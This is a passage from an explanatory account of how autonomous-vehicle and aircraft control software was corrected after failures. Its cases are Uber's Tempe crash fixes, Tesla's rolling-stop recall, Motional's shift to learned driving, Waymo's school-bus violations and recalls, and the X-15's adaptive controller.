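Uber's engineers changed the parts of the software that had failed in the timeline. The new version could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road at any point, and it kept an object's past positions when it reclassified the object. Uber shortened the one-second delay in stages and then removed it. The car would now brake hard even when it could only reduce the force of a collision and not prevent it, and its braking could build up four times as fast.

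The last change, raising the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³, may have mattered more than removing the delay, which was the most conspicuous fault in the log. Under the old limit, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s², but only 1.2 seconds remained when the car recognised the emergency. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at once would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 31 and 35 mph under the old limit, and to about 23 mph under the new one.

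To test the changes, Uber replayed the circumstances of the crash in simulation with software from September 2018. The new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking early enough to prevent the crash. But according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, that software also included other changes, and Uber had planned some of its improvements before the crash. The simulation therefore supports the new version as a whole but does not show how much each correction contributed.

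Uber also reported that removing the delay had not led to more false alarms. But it had resumed testing at a maximum of 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, whereas the Tempe car had been allowed to drive at 45 mph. Braking hard for a false alarm is more dangerous at higher speeds, and a car on a one-mile loop encounters few unexpected situations, so the result was weak evidence about the roads where Uber had tested before.

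Uber also restored the Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking, which it had disabled whenever its own software was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the car had no way to decide which braking command took priority. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with its system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed perfect sensors. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on the priority between the systems so that both could run together.

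The NTSB report is also relevant to Welsh's assumption about Uber, because the prediction and braking behaviour it describes came from stated design choices, including numerical thresholds that engineers could find and change. The software in the fatal crash was a year newer than the 2017 software, so the report does not settle how the car made decisions in 2017. But for the fatal crash, investigators could answer much of the question Welsh thought Uber might be unable to answer. The timeline leaves one gap of the kind he described, since it records that the classification kept changing but not what in the sensor data made it change.

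### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla's *rolling stop* was a written behaviour that worked as intended but was unacceptable. From October 2020, cars testing the company's Full Self-Driving software could roll at up to 5.6 mph through junctions where every road had a stop sign. According to Tesla's recall report, a car did this only if every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less, and the car had a clear enough view and detected no moving vehicles, cyclists or pedestrians nearby. Many people drive this way, but it is illegal.

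In January 2022 Tesla discussed the function with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. It then recalled nearly 54,000 cars and switched the function off with a software update. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the function. Like MCAS, the function did what its specification required. Tesla could list the exact conditions under which the cars rolled through stop signs, so nobody had to infer the reason from their behaviour.

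Switching the function off was an explicit fix, but it removed only one cause of incomplete stops. In February 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars because of several problems with the same software, including that a car might enter a junction with a stop sign without stopping completely.

Tesla then replaced much of the written program. Version 12, which reached customers widely in early 2024, used a single neural network to drive on city streets. Tesla said in the release notes that the network was trained on millions of video clips and replaced more than 300,000 lines of code. This kind of learning differs from Welsh's "ouch" because a network trained on recorded driving imitates what drivers did, and can learn without crashing or receiving a penalty.

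Imitation makes the rolling stop harder to remove. If the drivers in the training clips roll through stop signs, the network will tend to do the same, and engineers have no separate function to switch off. They can add clips of complete stops and retrain the network, but they then have to check whether the car has also started stopping where it should not. They could instead enforce a written limit outside the network that requires zero speed at the line. That restores a rule anyone can audit, but it works only for stop signs the car detects. The stopped school buses behind Waymo's recalls raise a similar problem.

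The same training can teach the car to edge round a delivery van without anyone writing a rule for it. The recordings contain both useful and illegal habits, and engineers have to find the illegal ones by testing.

### Why Motional changed its method

NuTonomy's history is the most direct test of Parker's argument. By 2019 the company belonged to the car-parts supplier Aptiv, which formed Motional with Hyundai in 2020. In 2023 Motional carried a small group of preselected riders in Las Vegas with nobody in the driver's seat. In 2024 Motional stopped its commercial operations and rebuilt its software around machine learning.

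In Tech Brew's *Hyundai-backed AV company Motional gets back on the road* (2026), Laura Major, Motional's chief executive, said that the company already had a safe driverless system but could not afford to expand it to cities around the world. For example, traffic lights may look different in the next city. With the new approach, she said, engineers do not have to redevelop that part of the system: "You just collect some data, train the model". Motional therefore gave up its earlier method to cover more places at a lower cost, not because of a crash. Cheaper expansion is the main argument for learning in an open world.

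The move from written rules to learned driving has been gradual. *Motional to launch fully driverless Level 4 robotaxis in Las Vegas* (Awan, 2026) describes a shift from separate programs for perception, decisions and control towards one learned process for planning the car's motion. Motional eventually wants to use "large driving models" trained on very large driving datasets. Major placed the current system somewhere between a set of specialised models and a single network that does everything. Motional also lists reinforcement learning among its training methods, so its cars now learn partly from rewards and penalties, which are given in simulation rather than on real roads.

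Some written limits remain around the learned planner. Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026) describes automatic emergency braking that runs alongside the main system on its own sensing and control hardware, a safeguard of the kind Uber had switched off in Tempe. If a monitored component goes too far outside its normal range, the car slows down and moves to a safe stop. Motional also restricts where and in what conditions its cars may drive. A remote worker can suggest a way out of a confusing situation but cannot steer, and the car's software can reject the suggestion.

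These limits cover much less than nuTonomy's ranked list. Emergency braking may prevent a frontal collision, but it does not determine whether the car should cross a centre line to pass a van. Motional now checks such behaviour mainly by measuring near misses, harsh manoeuvres and compliance with traffic rules. A rulebook could help here without controlling the car, because it can score outcomes from any kind of planner. Engineers could run a learned planner through thousands of scenes and list every case where it broke a higher-ranked rule to satisfy a lower-ranked one. They would still need to find out why it chose badly in those cases.

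### How Motional tests the learned system

Motional tests changes to its software every day. Promising versions become release candidates, and the best of these go through a longer validation campaign. Motional's *Safety Drives Us* says that every update must pass regression tests, tests on the car's hardware, and replays of hundreds of thousands of miles of recorded driving before it reaches public roads. The company looks for the root causes of safety problems, and a board of senior managers decides whether a version may drive without an operator.

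Replays can show whether a new version would repeat an old mistake, but they become less reliable as the new version's behaviour departs from the recording. Suppose the recorded car braked and a cyclist then moved in front of it. If the new version does not brake, the cyclist might wait instead, so the simulator has to predict the cyclist's response. Motional also tests in invented scenes, which can include situations too rare or dangerous to test on the road, and on closed tracks, where it can compare the simulation with a real car.

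Motional puts each major release through the equivalent of 15 years of simulated driving. If that means continuous driving, it is about 131,000 hours. Mobileye's researchers used an estimate of about one fatal accident per million hours of human driving. At that rate, a system as dangerous as a human driver would have an 88% chance of completing 15 years of ordinary driving without a fatal accident. The simulated driving can still find many faults, especially if Motional fills it with difficult scenes, but the number of years alone is weak evidence of how often the system would have fatal accidents.

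Motional's road record has similar limits. The company reports more than 2 million autonomous miles without an at-fault incident. If the miles were alike, this would show with 95% confidence that the rate of such incidents was below about one per 670,000 miles. But the miles cover several generations of vehicle, including years before the company rebuilt its software. On supervised miles, an operator could also prevent a crash, so those miles cannot show how often the car would have crashed on its own.

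Outside reviewers have examined some of this evidence. TÜV SÜD, an independent safety assessor, confirmed that Motional's safety-case programme followed an industry guideline and reviewed the structure of the argument and supporting evidence. Uber checked the safety case against its own requirements. These reviews make it harder for Motional to overlook a missing test, but they do not measure how often its cars crash.

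### What an investigator can still find out

If one of Motional's cars hit someone, investigators would have more information than one might expect from Iagnemma's warning. The car records data about its automated driving around a collision, and it is not allowed to drive itself again until the company has reviewed and cleared it. According to Motional, the system still tracks separate objects and predicts their paths before it plans a route. Investigators could use records of those steps to produce a timeline like the one from Tempe, showing whether the car had detected the person and what path it had predicted for them.

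The car's final choice would be harder to explain. If the car had seen a pedestrian, predicted her path correctly and still driven on, engineers could find which written rule had taken priority. With a learned planner, they could replay the scene with small changes, such as moving her a metre or removing a parked van, and see when the car began to brake. This can reveal what affected the decision, but it does not identify a rule that they can correct.

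To recover some of this explanation, Motional and researchers at MIT have proposed a "Concept-Wrapper Network" meant to make black-box driving systems more interpretable. Russell Ong, a former employee of the self-driving company Zoox, told Tech Brew that it can still be hard to understand why such systems make their decisions, which makes it hard to validate them publicly. A company moving further towards a single network also risks losing the intermediate records that made the Tempe investigation possible, unless it deliberately keeps them.

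Motional has accepted this loss in return for wider coverage, but it has only begun to show how much it has gained. On 2 December 2026 it started fully driverless commercial rides through Uber in Las Vegas (Nam, 2026, *Hyundai Motor's Motional begins commercial service of robotaxi in Las Vegas*). The service covers the Strip, downtown and other busy areas, at the same fares as ordinary rides. It opened with only a handful of cars, though Motional plans to add more by the end of the year (Dnistran, *Hyundai's Robotaxi Service Is Now Fully Driverless*). Hyundai's executive chair, Chung Euisun, admitted that the group was behind Tesla and Chinese carmakers, and expected to catch up in about two years.

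Motional's older software had already carried riders in Las Vegas without an operator. The company plans to expand to Pittsburgh next, where the narrow, winding streets, bridges and tunnels have little in common with the wide grid of Las Vegas. The amount of new engineering the cars need in Pittsburgh, beyond new data, will be a better measure of what Motional gained by changing its method than their performance in Las Vegas.

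## Waymo's corrections for stopped school buses

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign. On most roads, drivers in both directions must then wait until the bus has finished. In autumn 2025, driverless cars run by Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, repeatedly drove past such buses, often after stopping for them first. Waymo found a cause within weeks and updated every affected car. In Austin, Texas, the violations became less frequent but continued for months, and in November 2026 federal regulators opened a second investigation to find out why.

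### What Waymo's driver learns and what checks it

Waymo has merged its many specialised models, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for traffic lights, into fewer, larger ones. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three learned parts. One network combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. A second, trained with Google's Gemini language model, interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle. A third uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and propose a path for the car. The system also produces an explicit list of objects and road features, which other programs can check.

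Waymo trains its driving software partly by reinforcement learning in simulation. A model called the Critic evaluates the driving, both in simulation and in recordings from real roads. When it flags poor driving on the road, Waymo generates a better response to the same situation, adds it to the training data and tests the retrained software in simulation. Waymo releases the new version only after a safety review, for which it has published criteria (Waymo, 2025). The cars therefore run a frozen policy, and a violation doesn't change how they drive until Waymo releases new software.

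On the road, a separate validation layer checks every path the driving policy proposes. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this layer "a hard backstop" that tests each plan against physical limits and traffic laws. The layer sits outside the driving policy, as a hard limit should, but it is itself based on AI and uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, so engineers cannot check it as easily as they can check Mobileye's formula for following distance.

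The driver, the simulator and the Critic also share an underlying model, so they may have the same blind spots. If that model misreads a bus's lights, the Critic might rate driving past as acceptable. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software said that even the best AI models "still hallucinate", and gave this as a reason not to rely on a single network for the whole task.

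### A feature meant to let buses through

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street to the right of a stopped school bus. The car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and past the extended stop arm on the other side. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA noted in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and judged that similar incidents had probably happened before.

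Waymo explained the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August, which most cars received in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then moved off to clear the road while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

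The feature had not caused this behaviour before. A change to one part of the software had broken something that depended on another part, the kind of side effect regression tests should reveal. The recall report does not mention whether Waymo had tested the August release with stopped school buses.

Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October while analysing a rise in cars passing buses. On 30 October a safety committee approved an urgent update outside the normal release schedule.

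| Date | Event | Austin school district's total since August |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2025 | Waymo starts the update and writes to the district | 14 |
| 14 November | Last violation in the district's first set of videos | 19 |
| 17 November | The update reaches the last affected car | 19 |
| 1 December | Waymo receives another citation | 20 |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles | |
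| Mid-January 2026 | The district updates its count | 24 |
| Early March | The district's police update their count | 25 |

Waymo filed the recall 23 days after finishing the repair. It owns all the cars, so it had no customers to notify, and the recall served mainly to put the defect and the remedy on record. The head of NHTSA's defects office had asked Waymo in a 24 November email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), whether a fix existed and whether a recall would follow.

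Waymo finished the update eight weeks after the first event it traced to this fault. The Boeing 737 MAX was grounded for 20 months while Boeing and the FAA worked on its repair. Waymo could move much faster because it controlled every car and did not need a regulator's approval before releasing the update, which nobody outside the company had checked.

### Counting violations in Austin

The Austin school district could see the results because all 519 of its buses had cameras. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated 20 November, listed 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five of them came after Waymo had assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that software updates were in place.

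Some or all of the cars in these five incidents may still have had the old software. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the last of the 19 videos to 14 November, three days before the update reached every car. Readers of Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) could easily conclude that the finished repair had failed, because it mentions the incidents directly after giving 17 November as the date of the update. The five violations show that Waymo reassured the district too early. Five in nine days was well above the district's average of 1.5 a week, but the violations provide little evidence about whether the finished update worked.

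Later citation counts are better evidence. The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers* quotes the district as saying that Waymo had received its 20th citation by 1 December. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* put the total at 24 by mid-January, while Education Week (2026) put it at 23. By early March the district had issued 25 tickets.

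That makes six more violations in the 16 weeks after the update, or about 13 weeks excluding school holidays. At the old rate, there would have been about 20. A drop this large is very unlikely to be chance. The update did not stop the violations, but it probably reduced them, unless Waymo's cars were meeting far fewer buses.

The fault described in the recall cannot explain all of the violations, and correcting it would have left any other faults in place. Waymo linked it to 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November, so at least seven of the district's 19 violations were not on Waymo's list. The fault affected cars that had stopped or were stopping, but NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* describes footage of some cars that never stopped. In Atlanta, schools told Education Week that they had recorded nine violations since May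 2025, which was three months before the faulty release.

### Half a day with seven buses

In early December, Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's buses, offered Waymo some buses and a car park for testing. Waymo brought two cars, the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers, and they worked together for four hours. "The unfortunate part is, after that, they had another two or three violations," Hafezizadeh told School Transportation News.

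In FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Waymo said it wanted data on how the buses' lights look in different patterns and conditions. This suggests a second problem, since the recall report attributed the illegal passes to the cars' reasoning about priority vehicles and did not mention trouble recognising lights. A car that fails to detect the flashing lights will drive past the bus however well it ranks its priorities.

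The later violations do not prove that the session was useless, because Waymo's cars could not benefit from the data until engineers had used it in a new release. According to an opinion piece in School Transportation News, that release came a couple of weeks after the tests, and some of the violations followed it. Others may have happened before the release.

Seven buses in a car park are also more useful for collecting examples than for testing a correction. A test would need moving traffic, low sun, rain, buses partly hidden behind other vehicles, and scenes that Waymo had not used in training.

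### A wrong answer from Michigan

At 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin approached a school bus from the opposite direction. The bus was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus.

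The Waymo car sent a question to *remote assistance*, a service in which people advise the cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car went by. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended. The car behind it did the same. There was no crash.

In this Austin case, the software stopped correctly and a person mistakenly released it, whereas the designers of the 737 MAX and Uber's test car had relied on people to correct the software's mistakes. Retraining the software to stop for buses would not have prevented the error, and neither would the November update, which addressed a different reason for moving again.

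The software still contributed, because it could not confirm whether the signals were active and then proceeded on one agent's wrong answer. Waymo could train its agents better, show them clearer video or require a second agent to agree. It could also forbid the car to pass while its own sensors detect an extended stop arm, whatever the agent replies. This hard limit would work only if the car recognised the arm, and its question to the agent suggests that it might not have.

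NHTSA had identified remote assistance as a possible weakness almost six weeks earlier. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), dated 3 December, it asked Waymo what part remote agents played around stopped buses, and how the car or the agents decided that it could proceed. The NTSB opened its own inquiry on 23 January. The inquiry also covers an incident two days after the first, involving a bus on a route for children with special needs. The NTSB's preliminary report in March did not give a probable cause.

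### "The Waymos were not learning"

Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the school district's police, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after getting a ticket. "The Waymos were not learning, and that was concerning to us," he said. Waymo had paid every ticket on time, so it evidently knew about the violations.

The remark accurately describes the software. A ticket is a penalty in the everyday sense, but no learning algorithm received it. The $300 fines went to the company, whose engineers had to decide whether and how to change the cars. Similarly, the fleet kept repeating a parking error, for which Popa (2026) counts 64 fines in *Waymo keeps parking in tow-away zones in Austin*.

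The School Transportation News opinion piece contrasts a 1% repeat rate among human drivers with Waymo's 24 violations. This comparison is less fair than it sounds, because it sets individual drivers against a whole fleet. There is some reason to treat the fleet as one driver, since its cars share the same software and a fault in one is likely to be in all of them. But that driver would be on the road in many places at once and would meet far more buses than any person does. When Waymo corrects a fault, every car improves, whereas a ticket changes the behaviour of only one motorist.

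The same piece calculates that one in four Waymo cars had illegally passed a bus, compared with one in 263 ordinary vehicles, which makes Waymo's rate about 65 times as high. This comparison does not adjust for how much each vehicle drives. If a robotaxi working all day met 20 times as many stopped buses as a private car, Waymo's rate per encounter would be about three times as high.

Waymo said in December 2025 that it believed the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Human drivers set a low standard, as the district had mailed more than 6,700 citations for passing its buses since August, and on 12 January five other vehicles passed the same bus as the Waymo car. But nobody can check Waymo's claim or its critics' claim without knowing how often its cars meet a stopped bus, and that number is missing.

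### The second federal investigation

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked. It covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles, nearly three quarters of those the company owns. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The agency could then ask for a new or wider recall.

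NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when the update was complete. This doesn't show that the remedy failed, because the period after the update was also much longer. If there had been 20 incidents in the nine weeks between mid-September and 17 November, and 21 in the next 35 school weeks, most would have come after the update, yet the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.2 to 0.6. With 100 later incidents, the rate would have risen to 2.9. Outsiders cannot tell which case is closer to the truth because the agency has kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

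The statement is still bad news for Waymo. In Austin, far more of the publicly reported violations came before the update than after it. For the national pattern to show more after the update, NHTSA must either have left out many of the early Austin cases or have found many later incidents that are missing from the district's public count.

Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (St-Pierre, 2026) specifies that this means citations involving school buses. If the claim is true of Austin, where every bus has cameras, it is substantial evidence of improvement. There were about 20 school weeks from April to early November, and at the autumn 2025 rate Waymo would have received about 30 citations. Receiving none would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate had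 fallen below about 0.15 a week, a tenth of what it had been. This assumes that the cars still drive near the buses at the same times and that the district still issues tickets in the same way.

The absence of citations is weaker evidence in places without such cameras. NHTSA also counts incidents that may not lead to a citation, such as passing a bus that is only starting to extend its stop arm. So Waymo can be right about the citations even if NHTSA has a long list of incidents.

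### How to tell whether a software remedy worked

The information NHTSA requested in December 2025 would settle much of this dispute. The agency asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. For each incident, it also asked for the exact software version, the video, any contact with a remote agent, and an explanation of the car's decision.

With the number of encounters, investigators could calculate a violation rate that accounts for the size of the fleet and the length of the school year. They could also work out how many encounters a convincing test would need. If human drivers illegally pass a bus in one of every 1,000 encounters (an invented figure), Waymo's cars would need about 3,000 encounters without a violation to show with 95% confidence that they do better, and about 30,000 to show that they are ten times better. Waymo's performance would be in question again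 after each new release that affects this behaviour, since a new release caused the original fault.

The software versions matter because Waymo introduced the update gradually. Between 5 and 17 November, cars with the old and new software were driving at the same time, perhaps on the same streets. If all five violations after Waymo's letter involved cars with the old software, that would suggest the update worked. If most involved updated cars, Waymo would have had reason to doubt the update before it reached the whole fleet.

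Investigators also need to sort the incidents by cause, because an explicit fix can work as designed while violations from other causes continue. Suppose, hypothetically, that 12 of 20 violations before an update came from the priority-vehicle fault, six from unrecognised lights and two from remote agents' mistakes. If the update eliminated the first cause, eight violations would remain over an equal period.

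### A written rule, retraining or both

The public description of the remedy is one sentence long. Waymo told NHTSA that the new software does not prioritize moving out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm extended. The software also includes unspecified "other enhancements" to the cars' behaviour around school buses.

This looks like a change to the order of two rules in nuTonomy's rulebook, but Waymo has not said publicly how it made the change. Its engineers could have written a condition that switches off the priority-vehicle feature near a stopped bus, or raised the penalty for moving off and retrained the driver in simulation. They could also have added corrected examples to the training data or changed the validation layer. According to The Verge Today, Mauricio Peña, who is in charge of safety at Waymo, answered concerns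 at a Senate hearing by saying that the company was evaluating each incident and developing fixes, some of which were already in the software. The light-pattern data suggests that at least some of this work involved training, though this is an inference.

With a written condition, Waymo's engineers could check that the car stays still whenever the software registers flashing lights, then separately test how often it fails to register them. With retraining alone, they would have to measure both together over many scenes, and check whether the cars had started stopping for parked buses that were not loading anyone.

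A written rule to remain stopped while the lights flash or the arm is out also needs exceptions. Drivers on the far side of a divided road usually do not have to stop. A bus may also break down with its arm extended, leaving the car stuck until remote assistance gives it permission to leave. Each exception creates another way for the car to go when it should not.

While Waymo looked for the causes, the district asked it to stop driving in Austin from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. on school days, but Waymo declined. This simpler limit would have worked whatever the cause, and anyone could have checked compliance by looking for the cars. It would also have taken them off the road for about eight hours each school day, including the busiest hours.

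In June 2026, Waymo issued a recall over closed freeway construction zones and began with an interim remedy, which reduces the risk while engineers work on a permanent correction. Regulators can then judge separately whether the cars are safe for now and whether the fault is gone. In the school-bus recall, Waymo reported one finished remedy, so the later violations cast doubt on both whether the cars were safe and whether the fault had been fixed.

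### Setting the violations beside Waymo's crash record

In December 2025, after well over 100 million driverless miles, Waymo reported that its cars had less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers. It has also reported a twelfth as many crashes that injure pedestrians. By August 2026 its total had passed 200 million miles. Waymo told NHTSA that the school-bus fault had caused no collisions, and that the cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus.

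These figures are a good reason to prefer a Waymo car to an average driver on an ordinary trip, but they contain almost no information about school buses. The Verge Today cites an NHTSA figure of 61 deaths caused by vehicles illegally passing school buses between 2000 and 2023, or about 2.5 a year. Americans drive roughly 3 trillion miles a year, so that is about one death per 1.2 trillion miles. In 200 million miles, cars as dangerous as human drivers around school buses would cause an average of 0.00017 such deaths, and cars 100 times as dangerous would cause 0.017. In either case the most likely number is zero, and Waymo's overall crash rate would look the same.

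Mobileye's example of the motorcyclist lying in the road illustrated the same problem. If regulators relied on the crash rate to find a fault of this kind, they would have to wait for children to be hurt. Violations and near misses provide evidence much sooner. In one of the five November videos, a student walked across the road in front of a Waymo car, and the car drove on past the bus while the student was still in the road.

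## Controllers that keep learning in service, and what regulators allow

If Waymo's cars learned in service, they could respond to a violation without waiting for a software release, but each change would put an untested version on the road. Aircraft designers tried a limited form of learning in service long before neural networks were practical. The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew at up to 6.7 times the speed of sound. The third X-15 carried a controller that adjusted itself throughout each flight. The controller was reliable on most of the aircraft's 65 flights, but on the last one it contributed to the loss of the aircraft and the death of the pilot.

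### How the X-15 adjusted itself

An aircraft's control surfaces push against the air, so the same movement has far more effect in dense air than near the edge of space. The controller therefore needs a different *gain*, the number it multiplies an error by to get a surface movement, in each condition. If the pilot commands a roll of 10° per second and the aircraft is rolling at 6° per second, a gain of 0.5 turns the error of 4° per second into a surface movement of 2°.

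The X-15's adaptive system, Honeywell's MH-96, set its gain by approaching the point of instability. Too high a gain makes each correction overshoot, and the loop oscillates. The MH-96 raised the gain until the mechanism that moved the control surfaces began a tiny oscillation at its natural frequency. Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, describe how it then held the gain there. A filter isolated signals near that frequency, and a circuit compared their strength with a fixed reference. A motor lowered the gain if the oscillation was too strong and raised it if it was too weak.

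This method did not require accurate aerodynamic data. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reports that the system coped with changes to the aircraft's shape and, in a simulator, gave acceptable handling to versions of the X-15 that pilots could not fly unaided. The system also compensated for some of its own faults. Each axis had two channels, and if one failed, the other raised its gain. Pilots noticed only one of the ten component failures in the programme. This compensation kept the aircraft flying, but it also means that a self-correcting controller can mask a fault until it can no longer compensate.

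The system often set the gain wrong. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's movements contained frequencies that passed through the filter, so the system lowered the gain unnecessarily. Very large signals saturated the electronics and masked the small oscillation, so the system raised the gain beyond the stable limit.

### The flight of 15 November 1967

Both errors occurred on the last flight, when Major Michael Adams flew the X-15 above 250,000 feet. In *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, Barshi, Statler and Orr trace the first to a motor in a wing-tip experiment, which began arcing a minute after launch. Managers had not required environmental tests for equipment they did not consider critical to flight.

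The electrical noise repeatedly drove the gain down. This would have mattered little in the atmosphere, where even the minimum gain gave acceptable handling, but above it the aircraft steered with small rockets. To save fuel, the MH-96 switched them on when the average gain rose above 90% and off when it fell below 60%. The rockets therefore stayed off most of the time Adams needed them, and nothing in the cockpit showed that they were off.

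Engineers had already corrected a similar problem during development. Sharp stick movements by the pilot had lowered the gain and switched off the rockets, so the engineers added a filter and made the switching rule more tolerant of brief dips in gain. This fixed that cause, but electrical noise could still produce the same failure.

Adams eventually switched to a separate manual control for the rockets. His main instrument had two display modes, and he apparently misread it and turned the aircraft further off its heading. Ground controllers had indications of malfunctions but told him his heading was "real good". The aircraft was flying sideways by the time it descended through 240,000 feet, and it entered a spin.

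The X-15 came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet. By then, large signals had masked the oscillation and the gains had risen to their maximum, which was far too high for the thickening air. The tail surfaces began to swing back and forth through 20° at their top speed of 26° per second. The aircraft used the same surfaces for pitch and roll, so Adams lost effective control of both. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds later, and he was killed.

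Barshi and colleagues conclude that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted the mission. They also think Adams could probably have prevented the final oscillation by disengaging the MH-96 when he took manual control, as he was supposed to. Thompson and Welsh also point to the shared surfaces and slow actuators, but write that the adaptive feature "cannot be absolved", because it was supposed to work despite such practical limitations. Like MCAS, the MH-96 worked as designed in a situation its designers had not considered.

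*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the only one in aerospace to kill a crew member on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. Investigators could follow the controller's part in it because the aircraft transmitted its gains, which fit on a single chart. If a neural network changed in flight, investigators might have to reconstruct thousands of weights at every moment.

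### Choosing the gains in advance

The other two X-15s used gains that the pilot selected. Engineers can also store a gain for each flight condition and let the controller look it up, a method called *gain scheduling*. Suppose a gain of 0.8 works when the pressure of the oncoming air is 200 pounds per square foot. The control surfaces are twice as effective at 400 and four times as effective at 800, so the engineers store gains of 0.4 and 0.2 for those pressures. At 600, the controller interpolates between them and uses 0.3.

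Like the cost table in ACAS X, the schedule is fixed before flight, so engineers can test every entry and the transitions between entries. But the entries are only as accurate as the aerodynamic data used to calculate them. If the pressure sensor reads 200 when the true value is 800, the gain will be four times too high. A schedule designed for an intact aircraft may also be useless after part of the tail breaks off.

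Thompson and Welsh doubted that most aircraft needed anything more. Pilots gave the X-15's fixed-gain and adaptive systems similar ratings except in thin air, where the adaptive system damped oscillations earlier during re-entry. But in NASA's report, an X-15 pilot called the adaptive aircraft "vastly superior" outside the atmosphere and during re-entry. Some of this advantage came from its single stick for rockets and control surfaces and from its automatic attitude hold, which engineers could also have given a fixed-gain aircraft.

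### What adaptive control shares with reinforcement learning

The MH-96 used *adaptive control*, in which engineers choose the form of the controller and an algorithm adjusts some of its parameters during operation. It was not a reinforcement learning system, because it had no reward function and did not search for a policy.

Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, describe an early example called the MIT rule, from 1958:

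change in θ = −k × e × (change in e per unit change in θ)

Here θ is a gain, k sets the speed of adaptation, and e is the difference between the system's output and that of a *reference model*, a formula for the desired response. Suppose the desired output is 1 and the aircraft produces half of what the controller demands. With a gain of 1, the output is 0.5 and e is −0.5. If k is 1, the gain rises by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Repeated corrections bring the gain towards 2, where e is zero.

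Q-learning also adjusts a number by a fraction of an error, but the error is in a prediction of future reward, so nobody has to specify the correct response as they do in adaptive control. Adaptive control researchers also usually try to guarantee stability before they consider whether the controller is optimal. The boundary between the two fields is not sharp, though, and a well-known 1992 paper is titled *Reinforcement learning is direct adaptive optimal control*.

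Both methods also have to balance learning against safe behaviour. A controller learns almost nothing about roll while an aircraft flies straight and level. To learn the correct values, it needs *persistent excitation*, meaning signals that keep varying in enough different ways. Rocking the wings could provide such signals, but few passengers would accept it. Adaptive control has an advantage here. Annaswamy and Fradkov explain that it can follow the desired response well before it has learned the correct values, and sometimes without ever learning them.

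*Online Algorithms and Policies Using Adaptive and Machine Learning Approaches* (Annaswamy, Guha and colleagues, 2021) combines adaptive control with reinforcement learning. An adaptive controller in an inner loop pulls the system towards its reference behaviour, while a reinforcement learning policy in an outer loop directs it towards better performance. If the policy was trained in simulation, the inner loop could compensate for some of the differences between the simulator and the real machine.

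### How a small vibration can defeat a stability proof

The MIT rule could make a system unstable, particularly when there was a delay between measuring an error and adjusting the gain. Researchers replaced it with rules that had stability proofs. In 1982, Charles Rohrs and colleagues showed that these rules could also fail if the real system differed slightly from the model in the proof.

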